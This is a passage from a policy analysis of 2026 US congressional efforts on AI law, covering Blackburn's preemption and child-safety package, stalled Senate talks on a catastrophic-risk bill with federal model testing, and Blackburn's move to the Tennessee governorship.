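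Thayer calls preemption "a bargain" in which "broader preemption demands broader federal protections". This is a useful test, and the House package does poorly on it because it weakened the main protection while asking states to give up more. Blackburn's package does better on child safety because it would restore the duty of care, but it may do worse than the Obernolte-Trahan draft on AI development. If Congress judged each subject separately, it might combine the Senate's KOSA, with a floor for child safety, and the House's federal duties on advanced AI.

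### The Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks

By September the Senate had turned its attention to catastrophic risk. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cited people familiar with the talks who said the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was a large part of the motivation. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. OpenAI was also urging Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements.

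The senators published no bill text. Stan, relaying a Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides and others close to the talks, describes a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Blackburn's March draft would have required developers to submit to federal testing but would not have let the government stop a release because of the results.

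The bill would also override state AI laws, though the report did not identify them. This exchange would differ from Blackburn's because it would replace state rules on advanced AI with federal rules on the same subject. A developer that no longer had duties under SB 53 would have a federal duty instead. If the bill also overrode state laws on chatbots or hiring, it would have the same mismatch as her package.

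The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also raised concerns about the talks. By September 29, negotiations had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

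None of these reports named Blackburn as a participant, and she does not appear to have said publicly whether she supported the bill. Its progress would probably have hurt her own package, because senators who had already passed preemption in a catastrophic-risk bill could not offer it again in return for KOSA.

### After the election

Blackburn won the Tennessee governorship on November 3 with 45.5 percent of the vote to 43 percent for Jerri Green, a Democratic member of the Memphis City Council. David Hatley, an independent, took 9.3 percent, according to *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (Skinner, 2026). *Tennessee elects first female governor* (Davis, 2026) calls the margin the closest in 130 years.

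Motycka reports in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement* that Blackburn is expected to resign from the Senate moments before her inauguration as governor on January 16. Tennessee's governor fills Senate vacancies, so that timing should let her choose her own successor. Rau (2026) reports in *Sen. Marsha Blackburn could appoint her own replacement in the Senate* that she wanted to do so. The appointee would serve until the election of November 2028. She could choose someone who supports her AI bill, but a newly appointed senator would not have her standing with either side of the preemption dispute.

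In December 2025, Blackburn promised to introduce the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act "in the new year". As of early December 2026, she does not appear to have done so, and no text of the June package has become public. The March discussion draft is still the only full version of her proposal. Bills that have not become law, including the child-safety package the House passed, expire when the current Congress ends on January 3. Blackburn could introduce her bill in the new Congress, but she would have less than two weeks left in the Senate and would be in the minority.

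Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January. They expect the patchwork of state laws to persist but think a federal standard is possible. Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship, and Klobuchar is leaving the Senate after winning the governorship of Minnesota. KOSA still has a senior sponsor in Richard Blumenthal, whose party will decide which bills reach the Senate floor. But Democrats will need Trump's signature to make KOSA law, and he could again ask for preemption in return.

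By then Blackburn will be deciding which state AI laws to sign. Duball observed in July that as governor she might turn her views on technology into the kind of state bills she was trying to restrain. If she signed a Tennessee law on chatbots and Congress later passed a federal ceiling, the ceiling could preempt that law.
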